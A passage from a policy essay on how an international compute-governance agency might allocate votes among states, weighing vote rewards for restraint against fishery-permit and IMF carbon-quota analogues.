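| A | 60 | 60% | 7.5% | −0.46 |
| B | 20 | 20% | 27.5% | −0.36 |
| C | 15 | 15% | 30% | −0.35 |
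| D | 5 | 5% | 35% | −0.33 |

Three of the four states gain votes, much as most of the fishing fleet gains, but A, the state that loses votes, holds most of the compute. It would be joining an agency in which the other members had 92.5% of the votes and could idle its chips. The participation problem is much worse for compute than for fish, because a state that rejects a treaty isn't bound by it, while a fishing company that rejects its free permits is still bound by the market and has to buy permits.

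The reward for restraint would also be small. If full control of the agency is worth 2.5% of the cost of the world's compute, losing 0.33 points costs D only about 0.8% of the price of a unit. For A the figure is 1.2%. In the fishing model, the ideal penalty is about 40% of the price of fish. Nobody has calculated the ideal figure for compute, but a penalty of around 1% would stop few data centres. Votes discourage building compute as weakly as they encourage it, and the agency would lose its most important member under this rule.

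Reverse grandfathering would also give states votes for each chip they hide, whereas compute-weighted voting gives them a reason to have inspectors count every chip. Inspectors already find small sites hard to detect. A newcomer without any compute would get 37.5 votes, or 27% of the new total, just for joining. Costello and Grainger find that new entrants do little harm in their fishery because small boats catch few fish, but here a state with no chips would have more votes than any of the original four.

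One advantage of the rule over ordinary grandfathering is that it can safely use a future counting date, because a state that raced to build before that date would lose votes. Governments could start holding back as soon as they believed the rule was likely. But if A will obviously refuse to sign, they have little reason to expect the rule, and the incentive disappears.

### The proposal to cut IMF votes for carbon emissions

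A proposal for the IMF shows how much powerful states could lose. CEPR, a Washington research institute, wants votes to reflect each country's responsibility for climate change. In the IMF's quota formula, it would divide each country's openness, which measures flows of trade and income, by the country's share of all carbon dioxide emitted since 1944, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

| Members | Current votes | Votes under the proposal |
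|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 5.64% |
| China | 6.1% | 5.36% |
| Small island developing states | 2.5% | nearly 21% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Advanced economies | 59% | 47% |

These estimates assume that members apply the formula as written, which they have not done with the existing one.

Small islands gain so much because the formula divides by emissions. Suppose an island has 0.01% of the world's trade and 0.001% of its emissions, while a large country has 10% of the trade and 20% of the emissions. The island's ratio is 10 and the large country's is 0.5, so the island scores twenty times as high with a thousandth of the trade. Subtracting a penalty, as Costello and Grainger do, avoids this. A compute treaty that divided any measure by a state's compute would give enormous weight to states with very little compute.

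CEPR expects the rule to encourage all countries to cut emissions, but a country's total since 1944 responds very slowly to cuts. If a country had emitted the same amount every year until 2019 and then halved its emissions for one year, its total would be only about 0.7% lower than if it had made no cut. The rule would mainly penalize countries for past emissions. A compute treaty could respond faster by counting only the chips that states have now, since chips last just a few years.

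The formula also rewards some states that few people would call climate leaders. CEPR acknowledges that Switzerland, Luxembourg and Singapore would gain because they trade relatively few goods and handle a lot of foreign money. Likewise, if a treaty counted compute by location, a state whose companies rented all their chips abroad would look restrained.

Members have not adopted the proposal. Tran (2024), in *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform*, objects that a country's emissions don't show how well it can help the IMF keep the world economy stable. One could similarly object to rewarding states for having little compute, since a state without chips contributes little to controlling them. CEPR would answer that those who suffer most from a danger should have a say in dealing with it. That reasonably supports giving them some votes, but it doesn't explain why the largest emitters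 would agree. Changing quotas takes 85% of the votes, so the United States can block the proposal alone. A country's quota also can't change without its consent, and CEPR itself thinks a reform this large is unlikely to pass.

### What large holders would need instead of votes

In Costello and Grainger's model, a larger fixed sum brings more firms in, and a government can pay that sum in money if necessary. A treaty can't raise every member's voting share in the same way, because the shares always add up to 100% and any increase for one member has to come from the others. A treaty that rewards restraint with votes therefore has to offer its largest members something other than votes.

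Protection from the agency would probably matter most to A. If the agency can idle half of anyone's chips, A could lose the use of 30 units, which cost $300 billion. The treaty could forbid the agency to idle more than a tenth of any state's chips without that state's consent. A's possible loss would then fall to $60 billion, however few votes it had. This guarantee would also limit the agency's powers in an emergency, so the treaty might let the assessor suspend the guarantee for thirty days.

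Belfield would guarantee access to advanced chips for states that meet safety standards. The United States would gain little from this because its companies design most of the leading chips, but other members would gain more, and China could gain a great deal. Guaranteed access also increases the number of chips in the world, so it suits an agency that limits training runs better than one that limits the stock of compute.

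A less ambitious version of the restraint rule could cut A's votes only if it overbuilt. An agency that limits the stock of compute could give each state a compute quota and the votes it had on a past counting date. A state would lose a set percentage of its votes for every 1% by which it exceeded its quota. A would start with 60% of the votes and could keep them by not adding compute, so it would have much less reason to stay out of the agency.

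The rate of loss would have to be steep. If A lost half a percent of its votes for each 1% of excess, it could build 40 units beyond a quota of 60 before losing its simple majority. At 5%, it would lose that majority after 4 units. The assessor would have to measure the excess, and any guarantee against idling should cover only the chips within the quota. Otherwise A could build beyond the quota, accept the loss of votes and still have the treaty's protection for the extra chips.
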